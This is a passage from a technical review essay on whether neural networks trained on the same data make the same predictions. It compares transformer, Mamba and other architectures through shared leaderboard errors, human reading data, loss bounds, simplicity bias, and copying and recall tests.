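Choshen and colleagues also tested a 5-gram model, which only counts sequences of words, trained on the same text as the small transformers. It did not follow the same pattern, and even when its average accuracy matched a transformer's, the two could succeed on different tests. Training on the same data was therefore not enough to produce the shared order, so the neural networks must have had some biases in common. Hacohen and colleagues' comparison of image networks with AdaBoost supports the same conclusion.

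Word frequency also complicates these results. A model that used only word frequencies got every pair right on seven of the 67 tests and every pair wrong on eight. Two models that both prefer common words would agree on some tests without having learned any grammar. This probably matters most early in training, because the transformers' correlation with the frequency model started high and dropped quickly.

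### Predicting how people read

People take longer to read unexpected words, and their brains respond to them differently, so researchers can use human readers as a common reference for comparing language models. *Revenge of the Fallen?* (Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen, 2024) compares 14 Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models this way, all trained on the Pile and ranging from 130 million to 3 billion parameters.

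The researchers used the models' log-probabilities to predict measurements from 12 earlier experiments. Six of these recorded the N400, an electrical brain response that is typically stronger for less expected words, and the other six recorded reading times. For each experiment, the researchers measured how well each model's predictions fit the human data.

Mamba usually fit the N400 data better than a Pythia model of similar size, but none of these differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Pythia fit the data from the two eye-tracking experiments better, and this advantage remained significant. With only 14 models, the study could easily have missed smaller differences.

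Model size had a clearer effect than architecture. Larger models fit the N400 data significantly better in four of the six N400 experiments, but fit reading times significantly worse in four of the six reading-time experiments. These effects mostly went in the same direction for all three architectures. Michaelov and colleagues note that differences between models of the same architecture tended to be much larger than differences between architectures.

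This is only indirect evidence that the models make the same predictions, because two models can fit human data equally well without agreeing on individual words. But these models had much more training than those in the 2025 study, so the result makes it less likely that architectures agree only at the start of training.

Some of the remaining difference between architectures may also come from how well each one predicts text. At a given size, Mamba predicted text better than Pythia, and RWKV did worse. When the researchers compared models with similar prediction error instead of similar size, Mamba's relative position fell in the experiments where better predictors fit people more closely and rose in those where they fit less closely.

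## What do shared errors among released language models show about their training data?

Controlled comparisons between language model architectures use few models, most of them small. Public leaderboards provide much more data, because they record how hundreds of released models answered the same questions. But released models differ in design, training data, size and developer all at once, so it is hard to tell what causes any agreement between them.

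### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues took 349 models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 71 from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, which includes proprietary models. For each pair, they calculated the same-wrong-answer rate:

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | mostly 10 | 4 |
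| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected from random choice | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs above that level | 100% | 97.5% |

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, unlike Tieman and Markou's question-by-question baseline, doesn't account for some wrong options being more tempting than others.

Models may favor a particular answer even when the prompt leaves out the question. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, William Bradley gave GPT-4o nine reading questions without the passages they were about, and repeated each one 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three of them, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When Bradley removed the questions too, the model still strongly favored certain options, in some cases the same wrong one. If other models favor the same wording, their answers will match even if they haven't learned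 the same falsehood about the subject.

A preference for certain answer letters could have a similar effect. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. One would expect such groups if some models lacked knowledge that several questions required. Apart from differences in overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for particular letters, and it depended on a single small model. Without that model, very little structure remained. But this method can only detect gaps that some models have and others don't. If all 24 models had learned from much the same text, they would have the same gaps, and the method would miss them.

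The amount of agreement also varies between studies. Bradley compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, the test behind the Hugging Face figures, and every pair matched more often than chance. The median pair exceeded chance by about six percentage points, which is 13 standard deviations because each pair had about 4,600 shared errors. Kim and colleagues found an excess of about 30 points. The two studies used different models and may have collected the answers differently, so 42.3% is not a fixed property of language models.

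### What the regression can and cannot separate

To find out which pairs agree most, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to all 60,726 pairs on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Leaving out the terms for accuracy, size and a few other features, it is

predicted agreement = 0.398 + 0.066 (if same company) + 0.076 (if same architecture)

An otherwise average pair of models with different developers and different architecture labels should agree on 39.8% of the questions both models get wrong, and a pair that shares both on 54.0%. Chance agreement is 12.7%, so most of the agreement above chance occurs even without a shared developer or architecture label. On Helm, where architectures are often unknown, sharing a developer adds only 0.022 to the agreement rate.

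The 0.076 is not a clean estimate of the effect of architecture. The label is the name of the software class that loads the model, and it can be misleading in several ways:

- Many models with the same label are modified versions of one trained model. The list includes dozens of variants of Qwen2.5, which share most of their training and started from the same weights.
- Models that different companies trained separately can have the same label. Falcon3, Yi-1.5 and a DeepSeek model all appear under Llama's.
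- Converting a model's file format can change its label. InternLM2.5 has its own label, but a version converted to Llama's format has Llama's.

Nearly all the labels also refer to transformers. The list contains only one Mamba model, so "different architecture" here usually means a slightly different transformer. The coefficient mixes the effects of shared weights, shared data and small differences in design.

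The labels may miss some relationships between models. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both missed roughly 3,100 questions, about 22% of the test, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of them, or all but about four. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models. Separately trained models would be very unlikely to match so closely, so the two may have a common origin, or the leaderboard's records may contain an error.

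The reported standard errors, about 0.001 for the architecture coefficient, are probably also too small, because the pairs of models are not independent observations. Each model appears in 348 pairs, so one unusual model affects all of them.

### Why more accurate models agree more

More accurate models also tended to agree more. For two models that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts an extra 5 percentage points of agreement on Hugging Face and nearly 14 on Helm. On Hugging Face, part of this increase comes from the models' similar accuracy, since the regression predicts that a pair with one strong and one weak model will agree about 2 points less than an average pair.

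Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA, their chance-corrected measure of agreement. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group, leaving out pairs from the same developer. Similarity rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and a set of reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard. The trend also appeared when they used only the models' chosen answers, and when they used ordinary error consistency, which suggests that it did not arise only because CAPA gives higher scores to confident models.

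Better models could also agree more on wrong answers because they make fewer ordinary errors. Suppose a test has 40 questions with a faulty answer key or a very tempting wrong option, and any two models choose the same wrong answer on all of them. On the other questions, models that err choose at random among nine wrong options. Two weak models that both miss 400 questions would give the same wrong answer on those 40 and on about 40 of the other 360, an agreement rate of 20%. Two stronger models that both miss 100 would match on the 40 and on about seven of the other 60, a rate of 47%. The rate more than doubles, although the stronger models are no more alike in how they answer either kind of question.

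To check whether difficulty explained their trend, Goel and colleagues sorted the questions by how many models got them right. Average similarity was nearly the same at every level of difficulty and rose slightly for the hardest questions. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, but it doesn't directly test whether stronger models still agree more when difficulty stays the same, because they averaged similarity over models of all abilities.

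The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which are further trained on examples of requests and good responses. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar examples. This would support an effect of the data used at the end of training, rather than the much larger body of text used at the start.

#### A Mamba model among transformers

Goel and colleagues also compared Falcon3 Mamba with a Falcon3 transformer from the same developer, and compared both with transformers from two other companies. All the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The CAPA scores were:

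| Pair | Base versions | Instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

They conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning, because the Mamba model was most similar to the transformer from its own family. But the table also contains evidence that architecture matters. In all four comparisons with a model from another family, the Falcon3 transformer was more similar to that model than the Mamba model was. Among the instruction-tuned versions, the Falcon3 transformer was more similar to Llama and Mistral than to the Mamba model.

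Accuracy could also explain some of this, because more accurate models tend to agree more. Goel and colleagues chose outside models whose accuracy was within five points of the Mamba model's, but they don't describe doing the same for the Falcon3 transformer. In Kim and colleagues' list, the instruction-tuned Falcon3 transformer scores 41% and the Mamba version 34%. The two Falcon3 models may also have had different training data, even though they have the same developer. The comparison therefore can't establish the effect of either architecture or data.

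### Similar answers to open-ended prompts

Agreement on free-form writing would be more striking than agreement on multiple-choice questions. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models give very similar answers to open-ended prompts, and that this threatens human creativity in the long run. In its best-known example, it describes the models' responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" as falling into just two clusters.

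Studies of this kind usually convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure how close the lists are. The result depends heavily on which responses are compared. Two metaphors about time will be closer to each other than to a cake recipe, whoever wrote them.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the 2025 paper for using responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues find that much of the reported similarity comes from answering the same prompt, although some effect remains. They also labeled what each response compared time to, and neither the labels nor three other analyses supported the claim that the responses form two clusters. Changing the prompt, a remedy the original paper had considered inadequate, reliably made the responses more diverse. They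 leave open whether the hivemind is real.

Human answers to the same prompt make a better baseline. According to Kim and colleagues, Wenger and Kenett (2025) found that on creative tasks, language models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did. This suggests that the models share something, but we can't tell from the comparison with people whether it comes from their data, their design or their later training.

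### Forecasts that share an outcome

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "Yes" on 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. All the questions already had a known answer. Spiro defined each model's error as

error = forecast − outcome

where the outcome is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. The errors of the three pairs of models had correlations of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Spiro concluded that the models act as a single oracle with some noise.

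These correlations are much less informative than they look, because both errors contain the same outcome. When the answer is Yes, neither error can be positive, and when it is No, neither can be negative. This makes the errors rise and fall together even if the forecasts are unrelated. If two sets of forecasts each have variance v and are independent of each other and of the outcomes, and a share b of the answers is Yes, the correlation between the errors is

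r = b(1 − b) / (b(1 − b) + v)

With evenly split answers and a variance of 0.05, this gives two streams of random numbers an error correlation of 0.25 / 0.30 ≈ 0.83, which is higher than that of any pair of models in the study.

The models were better than random, so a fairer check uses forecasters with some skill. Suppose half the answers are Yes, and two forecasters put the probability of Yes at 65% on average when the answer is Yes and 35% when it is No. Their forecasts vary independently around these averages, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

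- The average error is −0.35 on Yes questions and +0.35 on No questions, which gives the two forecasters a shared variance of 0.35² = 0.1225.
- Each forecaster's independent variation adds 0.2² = 0.04.
- The correlation between their errors is 0.1225 / 0.1625 ≈ 0.75.

These forecasters would have a Brier score, or average squared error, of 0.1625. The three models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. So forecasters about as good as the models could produce correlations like those Spiro reports, even if they had nothing in common except some knowledge of the answer.

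Spiro neither corrects for the shared outcome nor lists it as a limitation. When Spiro excludes questions whose answers the models had probably learned in training, the average correlation barely changes, from 0.77 to 0.78. The shared outcome still affects this result, because it accounts for more of forecasters' errors when they know less, and the models did only slightly better on the remaining 414 questions than someone who always answered 50%.

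A simple correction is to calculate the correlations separately for questions that resolved Yes and questions that resolved No. Within each group the outcome is constant, so any correlation must come from the forecasts. The models' forecasts would probably still correlate, because some events are plainly less likely than others. Human forecasts on the same questions would provide a baseline for this correlation. Spiro compares the models with human correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but takes these from other research.

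The study's evidence about training data has the same weakness. Spiro averaged the errors within each of five topics. Before ChatGPT's release, the human forecasters' average errors correlated strongly with the models' (r = 0.87). On technology questions, for example, both overestimated the chance of Yes by 0.25. Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from their training text. But if unusually few of the predicted events happened in one topic, both people and models would appear to overestimate the chance of Yes there. With only five topics, the correlation is also not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053).

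Kim and colleagues' leaderboard results compare the chosen options directly, so the shared outcome doesn't affect them, but it does affect the third test. In that test, 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions, and the researchers calculated each model's error by subtracting the same human rating from its rating. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65 for the errors and 0.64 for the ratings themselves. So the models clearly gave similar ratings, but some of that similarity should come from real differences between applicants.

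### Why released models can't isolate the data

To attribute shared errors to shared data, researchers would need to know how much training text each pair of models has in common. They could then test whether pairs with more overlap agree more, after accounting for design and accuracy. None of these studies includes that overlap, because most developers don't disclose their training data. The models probably share a lot of text, since they all learn from the public web, but there is no known group of similar models trained on something else to compare them with.

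Most of the models are transformers, so their architectures vary too little to serve as a comparison. If two transformers make the same mistake, the cause may be their data, their shared inductive biases, or both. Spiro lists overlapping data, similar training on human feedback and the shared transformer design as possible causes, but does not try to separate them.

Later training can also make models more alike or less alike. A 2024 study by Wu and others, described by Kim and colleagues, found that a model's code varied less than the code in its training set, and that the narrowing was worse in models trained on human feedback. The original dataset would therefore not fully predict such a model's output. In Bradley's comparison, the errors of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B differed sharply from those of every other model, while the base version was not unusual. The two versions have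 the same architecture and initial training, so the difference must have arisen later.

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. Goel and colleagues excluded pairs of models from the same developer partly for this reason, but developers can also train on other companies' outputs. A model that learns an error this way gets it from its training data, but the error may have originated in the design or training of the model that wrote the text. In that case, data and architecture are not separate explanations.

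These studies do show that models from different companies don't provide independent judgments. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it usually overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. They also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the quarter of applicants they ranked highest. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% received none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared errors may not explain all of the difference.

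However, released models don't agree on everything. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by how strongly each one affected a model's responses. The rankings barely correlated between model families, for example 0.12 between Phi-3 and Llama 3 70B and −0.04 between DeepSeek-R1 and o3. The exception was a correlation of 0.44 between o3 and GPT-4o mini, both made by OpenAI. Noisy rankings could also produce low correlations, and repeating the test on a single model would show how much of the disagreement is real.

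## Why would the data fix a model's behavior, and where can it not?

One mathematical reason to expect networks trained on the same data to agree is that training rewards them all for the same predictions, whatever their architecture.

Most classifiers and language models learn by minimizing cross-entropy loss. If a network gives the correct answer a probability q, its loss is −ln q, in units called nats. Suppose a collection includes blurry photographs that nobody can tell apart, 60% of them showing wolves and 40% dogs. A network that gives "wolf" a probability q on these photographs has an average loss of

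−0.6 · ln q − 0.4 · ln(1 − q)

The result is 0.693 for q = 0.5, 0.673 for q = 0.6 and 0.696 for q = 0.7. The lowest value is at 0.6, the true share of wolves.

The same holds for any number of possible answers. If p stands for the true probabilities of the answers given the input, and q for the network's,

average loss = entropy of p + KL(p, q)

The entropy depends only on the source of the data, and the KL divergence is zero only when q equals p. The best possible predictor therefore gives the true conditional probabilities, and the architecture does not appear in the formula. For image generators trained with squared error, the equivalent best predictor is the exact denoiser.

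Best predictors also make the same errors when each gives its most probable answer. On 1,000 of the blurry photographs, each assigns "wolf" a probability of 60%, so each answers "wolf" every time and is wrong about the same 400 dogs. Their error consistency (κ) is 1, although their internal computations may have nothing in common. If each instead drew its answers at random from its own probabilities, as language models often do, two best predictors would agree on only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of these photographs.

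### A bound for imperfect models

Real networks only approximate the best predictor. A network's excess loss ε is KL(p, q), the divergence between the true probabilities p and the network's predictions q, averaged over all inputs. It limits how far q can be from p on average.

The usual measure of that distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two predictors give to any set of answers. It ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap. If one network gives "wolf" a 50% probability and another gives it 70%, their total variation distance is 0.2.

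The bound takes three steps:

- Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the distance between p and q on any one input to √(KL(p, q)/2).
- The average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, so the average distance over all inputs is at most √(ε/2).
- The distance between two networks' predictions is never more than the sum of their distances from p.

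Together these give

average distance between the networks ≤ √(ε₁/2) + √(ε₂/2)

| Excess loss of each network (nats) | Largest possible average distance |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1 (no limit at all) |

The bound can be nearly exact, as in the wolf example. The networks that give "wolf" a probability of 50% and 70% have excess losses of about 0.020 and 0.023. With those losses, the bound allows a distance of up to 0.21, and the actual distance is 0.2.

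The bound is weak in practice. Halving it requires cutting both excess losses to a quarter. It also assumes the worst case, in which the networks deviate from the true probabilities in opposite directions. Two networks that both wrongly put "wolf" at 70% agree perfectly, but the bound does not account for agreement that comes from a shared error.

Networks can also give very different answers when the distance is small. Suppose every photograph is equally likely to show a wolf or a dog. A network that always gives "wolf" a 60% probability and one that always gives it 40% each have an excess loss of only about 0.02, but their top choices differ on every photograph.

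A language model's excess loss adds up over successive tokens. At 0.02 nats per token, the total reaches 0.5 nats after 25 tokens, and the bound no longer limits how much two models' distributions over whole passages can differ. Nobody knows the entropy of natural text, so researchers can measure the difference between two models' losses but not how far each is above the minimum.

### Where the argument stops

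The argument is about the source of the data, whereas Betker's claim is about the dataset. In a typical set of labeled photographs, each image appears once, with one label. Any network that assigns probability 1 to every recorded label reaches the lowest possible training loss, whatever it predicts for other photographs. Diffusion training avoids this problem because it defines a best estimate for every noisy image.

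A network that predicts perfectly on new photographs from the same source as its training data may still do anything on photographs the source never produces, because those don't affect its loss. If every wolf in the source stands on snow and no dog does, a network that detects snow and one that detects wolves can both be optimal, yet disagree about a wolf on grass. When two rules fit equally well, which one a network learns depends on the learner's inductive bias.

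The bound is also of little use if one network can't get near the optimum. DA, the model in McCoy and colleagues' experiments that ignores word order, has to make the same prediction for "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor", even when the premise is "The doctor paid the actor" and implies only the first. DA does best on such a pair by giving implication a probability of 50% for both sentences, which gives an excess loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats per sentence that further training can't remove.

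### Simple statistics first

Since real networks agree more than the bound requires, they probably fall short of the optimum in similar ways. This may be because they learn the same things in the same order. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reported that networks first learn an essentially linear classifier. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, studied which properties of the data a network uses first.

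The researchers used three artificial versions of CIFAR-10. In the crudest, the images of each class matched the real ones in their average and in the correlations between pixels, but were otherwise random. A set of GANs generated the second version, and a more accurate diffusion model generated the third. The researchers trained separate copies of ResNet-18 on the real images and on each artificial version, then tested all of them on real images.

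The network trained on the crudest version of the images matched the accuracy of the one trained on real images for about 50 steps, or an eighth of a pass through the data. The network trained on GAN images matched it for about 1,000 steps, and the one trained on diffusion images for about 2,000. So early in training, the network learned little more from the real images than it would have from averages and correlations.

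Refinetti and colleagues found the same progression in a fully connected network, two other CNNs and a ViT. It also appeared in a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, so it doesn't depend on random starting weights.

The order in which a single artificial neuron learns the statistics of its training images can be derived mathematically. When the weights are small, the leading term in each update depends only on the difference between the average images of the two classes. The next term adds the correlations between pixels, and later terms add more complex statistics. This derivation doesn't readily extend even to a two-layer network, so the evidence for larger networks is experimental.

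Some architectures ended up using different statistics from others. After long training, the fully connected network did better on real images if it had learned from the crudest version than from the GAN images, while LeNet, a small CNN, did better if it had learned from the GAN images. Refinetti and colleagues compared overall accuracy rather than answers to individual images, and used only CIFAR-10.

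Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks on real images and tested them on artificial ones. In one test, they edited images from one class as little as possible to make their averages and correlations match those of another class. After about 1,000 training steps, ConvNeXt V2 assigned more than 40% of the edited images to the new class, compared with 10% for guessing. All the networks they tested, including the transformer Swin V2, showed this effect to some degree, and network size made little difference.

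Language models behaved similarly. Belrose and colleagues tested the Pythia models on random text that matched real text only in its frequencies of single words or of two-word sequences. The models became good at predicting the first kind before the second, and the random seed had very little effect on this. All the Pythia models are transformers, but Michaelov and colleagues' comparison with Mamba and RWKV suggests that the order holds for other architectures too.

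This theory explains agreement early in training better than agreement at the end. Belrose and colleagues found that image networks later stop relying on these simple statistics, and their accuracy on the artificial images often falls below chance. Two fully trained networks must therefore agree for some other reason, unless learning the same simple statistics first also leads them to learn the same complex patterns later.

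It is also unclear whether the order comes from the networks or the data. *Position* (2026) suggests that networks may learn frequent patterns first, and that these tend to be simple in natural data. In that case the data would set the order, as Betker's view implies. One could test this with a dataset in which a complex pattern is more common than a simple one.

### Shared features

*On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (Jiang, Baek and Kolter, 2023) offers an explanation that also covers trained networks. It proposes that networks make the same mistakes when they have learned the same features, and that they are more likely to learn features that appear in many images.

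Researchers trained 20 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random selection of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. They defined a network's features as the 50 directions in which its last layer of activations varied most. They counted features from two networks as the same if their values rose and fell together across the test images.

A few features appeared in many images, while most were rare. The more images a feature appeared in, the more networks had learned it. Networks that shared more features also tended to share more errors. Even the least similar pairs shared at least 35% of their errors. Networks that erred independently, with the same average accuracy of 84.5%, would share about 16% at most.

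Jiang and colleagues then built a simplified mathematical model with two classes. Some images contain a few common features, and the others contain a larger number of rare ones. Each network learns a limited number of features and is more likely to learn common ones. It classifies an image correctly if it has learned at least one of the image's features, and otherwise guesses.

In one of their examples, 70% of images are of the common kind. Each class has 20 common features, of which an image contains five and a network knows seven. Each class also has 180 rare features, of which an image contains ten and a network knows three. The chance that the network knows none of an image's features is

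- C(13, 5) / C(20, 5) ≈ 0.08 for a common image
- C(177, 10) / C(180, 10) ≈ 0.84 for a rare one

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Since half of the guesses are right, overall accuracy is 0.7 × (1 − 0.04) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.42) ≈ 84%. Two such networks are both guessing on about 71% of the rare images but less than 1% of the common ones, so nearly all their shared errors involve rare images. This would be one source of shared image difficulty.

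However, Jiang and colleagues assume that networks with features in common usually guess alike, with a probability of 90% in this example. This is the most important step here, because two networks that guessed independently would often be wrong on different images. The assumption is based on the experiment rather than derived, so the model cannot also explain the experiment's result. In the model, architecture matters only through the number of features a network can learn.

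They also compared 24 networks with different architectures, including versions of ResNet, VGG, DenseNet and MobileNet, all trained on CIFAR-10. Networks that shared more features again made more of the same errors, and the relationship was stronger than among the ResNet-18 networks. But some pairs with few features in common still made similar mistakes, so shared features can't be the only cause. All 24 networks are CNNs, so the result may not extend to transformers.

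The evidence is also partly circular. A network computes its answer directly from its last layer, so two networks with similar activations there will usually give similar answers. Comparing features from earlier layers would be a more independent test.

### The case for universality

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues more broadly that networks share many behaviors regardless of architecture because natural data have a common structure. For example, the strength of a pattern falls off as a power of its frequency in many kinds of images and sounds, and word frequencies follow a power law in many languages. Any architecture that works well on such data needs biases that suit this structure, so successful architectures should have similar biases.

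The paper also cites evidence that networks' internal representations become more alike as they get larger and more accurate, even across architectures and between vision and language models. It compares this to physics, where very different materials can behave alike at large scales because most microscopic details stop mattering. Unlike Betker, the paper attributes the agreement to structure that many datasets share rather than to the particular dataset.

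An experiment in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) supports the idea that different architectures share biases. As in Scimeca and colleagues' tests with color and shape, networks relied on the simplest of several features that each predicted the label. This experiment included recurrent networks as well as fully connected and convolutional ones. When the researchers scrambled the simplest feature, the networks did no better than chance.

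The most serious objection concerns how researchers measure similarity inside networks. The universality paper cites a 2026 study by Gröger and others, which found that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the measure. In Usama and Chang's control, for example, untrained language models had a higher average CKA than trained ones. If one measure shows convergence and another doesn't, the claim that networks converge on the same representation has no clear meaning until researchers can justify a choice of measure. The universality paper lists this as an open problem, along with the range of settings in which convergence occurs.

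This objection doesn't apply to comparisons of outputs, so the matching new pictures that different diffusion architectures generate are better evidence for shared biases than any similarity score for internal activations.

But the architectures in these comparisons may be alike because developers keep only the designs that do well on photographs and text. BagNet-9, a deliberately limited design, agreed with ResNet-50 much less than a transformer did. Widely used architectures can also fail on unusual data. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes a study of transformers and recurrent networks on rules that depend on only a few of many binary inputs. The transformers' bias toward simple rules was so strong that they failed to learn the correct rule from some specially constructed noisy datasets.

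## On which tasks do architectures trained on the same data still differ?

Most comparisons so far used ordinary photographs or text, where any successful network has to learn much the same things. Architectures can differ far more on tasks that expose a particular weakness. The best-documented differences arise when a model's memory is too small for the task, when the training data fit more than one rule, or when the result depends on the model's initial weights.

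### Copying with a fixed-size memory

A recurrent or state-space model keeps everything it has read in a state of fixed size. A state of b bits can take at most 2ᵇ different values. When the model has to repeat a string it has just read, its answer depends only on the state, so it can give at most 2ᵇ different answers. There are Dᴸ possible strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of D. If all of them are equally likely,

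P(exact copy) ≤ 2ᵇ / Dᴸ

With a vocabulary of 32, each random token carries log₂ 32 = 5 bits, so a state of 10,000 bits can hold at most 2,000 tokens. The chance of an exact copy is at most 1 in 32 for a string of 2,001 tokens, and at most about 1 in 10¹⁵ for 2,010 tokens. More training data can't raise this limit, and more weights can raise it only if they also enlarge the state.

*Repeat After Me*, a paper from the Kempner Institute, proves a version of this limit and shows that transformers avoid it. A transformer stores activations for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the input. To copy a string, it can find where the last few tokens it wrote appear in the original, then output the token that follows them there. A two-layer transformer can copy very long random strings this way.

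In practice, states are often large enough that the limit shouldn't matter. For example, 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each could hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. But a model may not learn to use its state that efficiently.

Researchers trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of letters. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as the Mamba models. When trained on strings of at most 50 letters, both architectures learned to copy strings of that length. As test strings grew beyond 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' fell more gradually.

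The transformers also differed from one another, depending on how they represented token positions. One version copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly, while another, which used a common method called RoPE, did much worse on long strings.

Changing the order of the input changed which models did better. The researchers gave the models a string and a short sequence from it, and asked what followed that sequence in the string. When the short sequence came after the string, the models had to remember the whole string, and the transformers did better. When it came first, a model could look for it while reading and ignore everything else. In this version, Mamba handled longer strings perfectly and outperformed some of the transformers.

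The same weakness appears in models trained on ordinary text. The researchers compared Pythia transformers with Mamba models, both trained on the Pile, by asking them to find a person's number in a made-up phone book. With 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer (410 million parameters) did better than the largest Mamba model (2.8 billion), even though Mamba had slightly lower loss on the Pile.

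### Recall in ordinary text

Phone books are rare in training data, but ordinary text also requires some recall. If a text contains "Hakuna Matata means no worries" and later repeats "Hakuna Matata means no", a model should predict "worries" next. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this ability contributes to the differences between architectures.

Researchers trained 17 language models on the Pile, spanning five architectures and 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Besides transformers, they tested designs such as Hyena, which use convolutions to mix information between positions, and RWKV, which they showed can be written as a convolution.

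To identify tokens that probably required recall, they looked for two-word sequences that had already appeared in the same passage but were uncommon in the training data. The second words of these sequences made up 6.4% of all tokens. For models with about 360 million parameters, the perplexities (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) were:

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
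|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |

On recall tokens, the transformer typically gave the correct token about 1.9 times the probability that RWKV did. RWKV was slightly better on the other tokens. Across the study, recall tokens accounted for 82% of the average gap between the transformers and the other models. Li and Merrill compared larger models and found the same weakness in a purely recurrent network on repeated phrases.

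Making the models larger didn't remove the difference. On recall tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41, compared with 3.43 for a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters that was trained on five times as much text. If "enough weights" can close this gap, as Betker's claim implies, it would take far more than a twentyfold increase.

Arora and colleagues attribute the gap to the fixed filters in these convolutions. The distance between a phrase and its repetition changes from one passage to the next, but the filters don't adapt to the text. Attention compares tokens directly, so it can find the earlier phrase at any distance. Arora and colleagues also proved that attention can solve a formal version of the recall task at a fixed width, while the convolutional models must become wider as the text gets longer.

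### Three architectures with 8 billion parameters

The largest controlled comparison here tests whether longer training removes these differences. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, Mamba and its successor Mamba-2, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. They then trained a transformer, a Mamba-2 model and a hybrid of the two on 3.5 trillion tokens. Models trained on the same amount of data used the same training settings.

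After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, the models had nearly the same average accuracy on five standard tests of language and common sense, between 67.9% and 68.6%. But on MMLU, with five worked examples in the prompt, the transformer scored 46.3%, while Mamba and Mamba-2 scored 28.0% and 29.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The gap came mostly from the question format. MMLU normally lists four options and asks for the letter of the correct one. When Waleffe and colleagues left out the list and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the text of each answer, all three models scored between 38% and 40%. The Mamba models seem to have learned about as much from the data as the Transformer, but had trouble connecting an answer with its letter.

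More training nearly closed this gap. The scores after 3.5 trillion tokens were:

| Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples | 50.1 | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| 12 standard tests, average | 53.2 | 54.7 | 55.8 |
| Nine tests with long texts, average | 40.7 | 34.3 | 40.8 |
| 13 artificial tests of retrieval and tracking, average | 77.6 | 52.1 | 82.0 |

The MMLU result supports Betker's condition that models need enough training to converge. If the researchers had stopped at 1.1 trillion tokens, they might have mistaken a delay in learning the format for a permanent difference. They trained only one model of each kind, so the remaining 1.4-point gap may be due to chance.

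In the phone book test, however, the transformer found the right number almost every time in phone books of up to about 4,000 tokens, the length of its training sequences. Mamba-2 failed on phone books longer than about 1,000 tokens, even after training on 3.5 trillion tokens.

Among the models trained on less data, Mamba and Mamba-2 often gave wrong phone numbers that had several correct digits in the right places. Their states had kept an approximate record of the phone book. The architectures would look more alike on a test that gave partial credit for such answers.

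These results compare scores, so they don't show how often the models gave the same answers.

### How much a few attention layers help

Only four of the hybrid's 56 layers used attention, yet it found numbers without error in phone books of up to 5,500 tokens. It also beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests. The hybrid's improvement over Mamba-2 must have come from the architecture, since both trained on the same data.

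The hybrid did not behave exactly like a transformer. Waleffe and colleagues trained both models further on sequences of about 16,000 tokens and tested them again:

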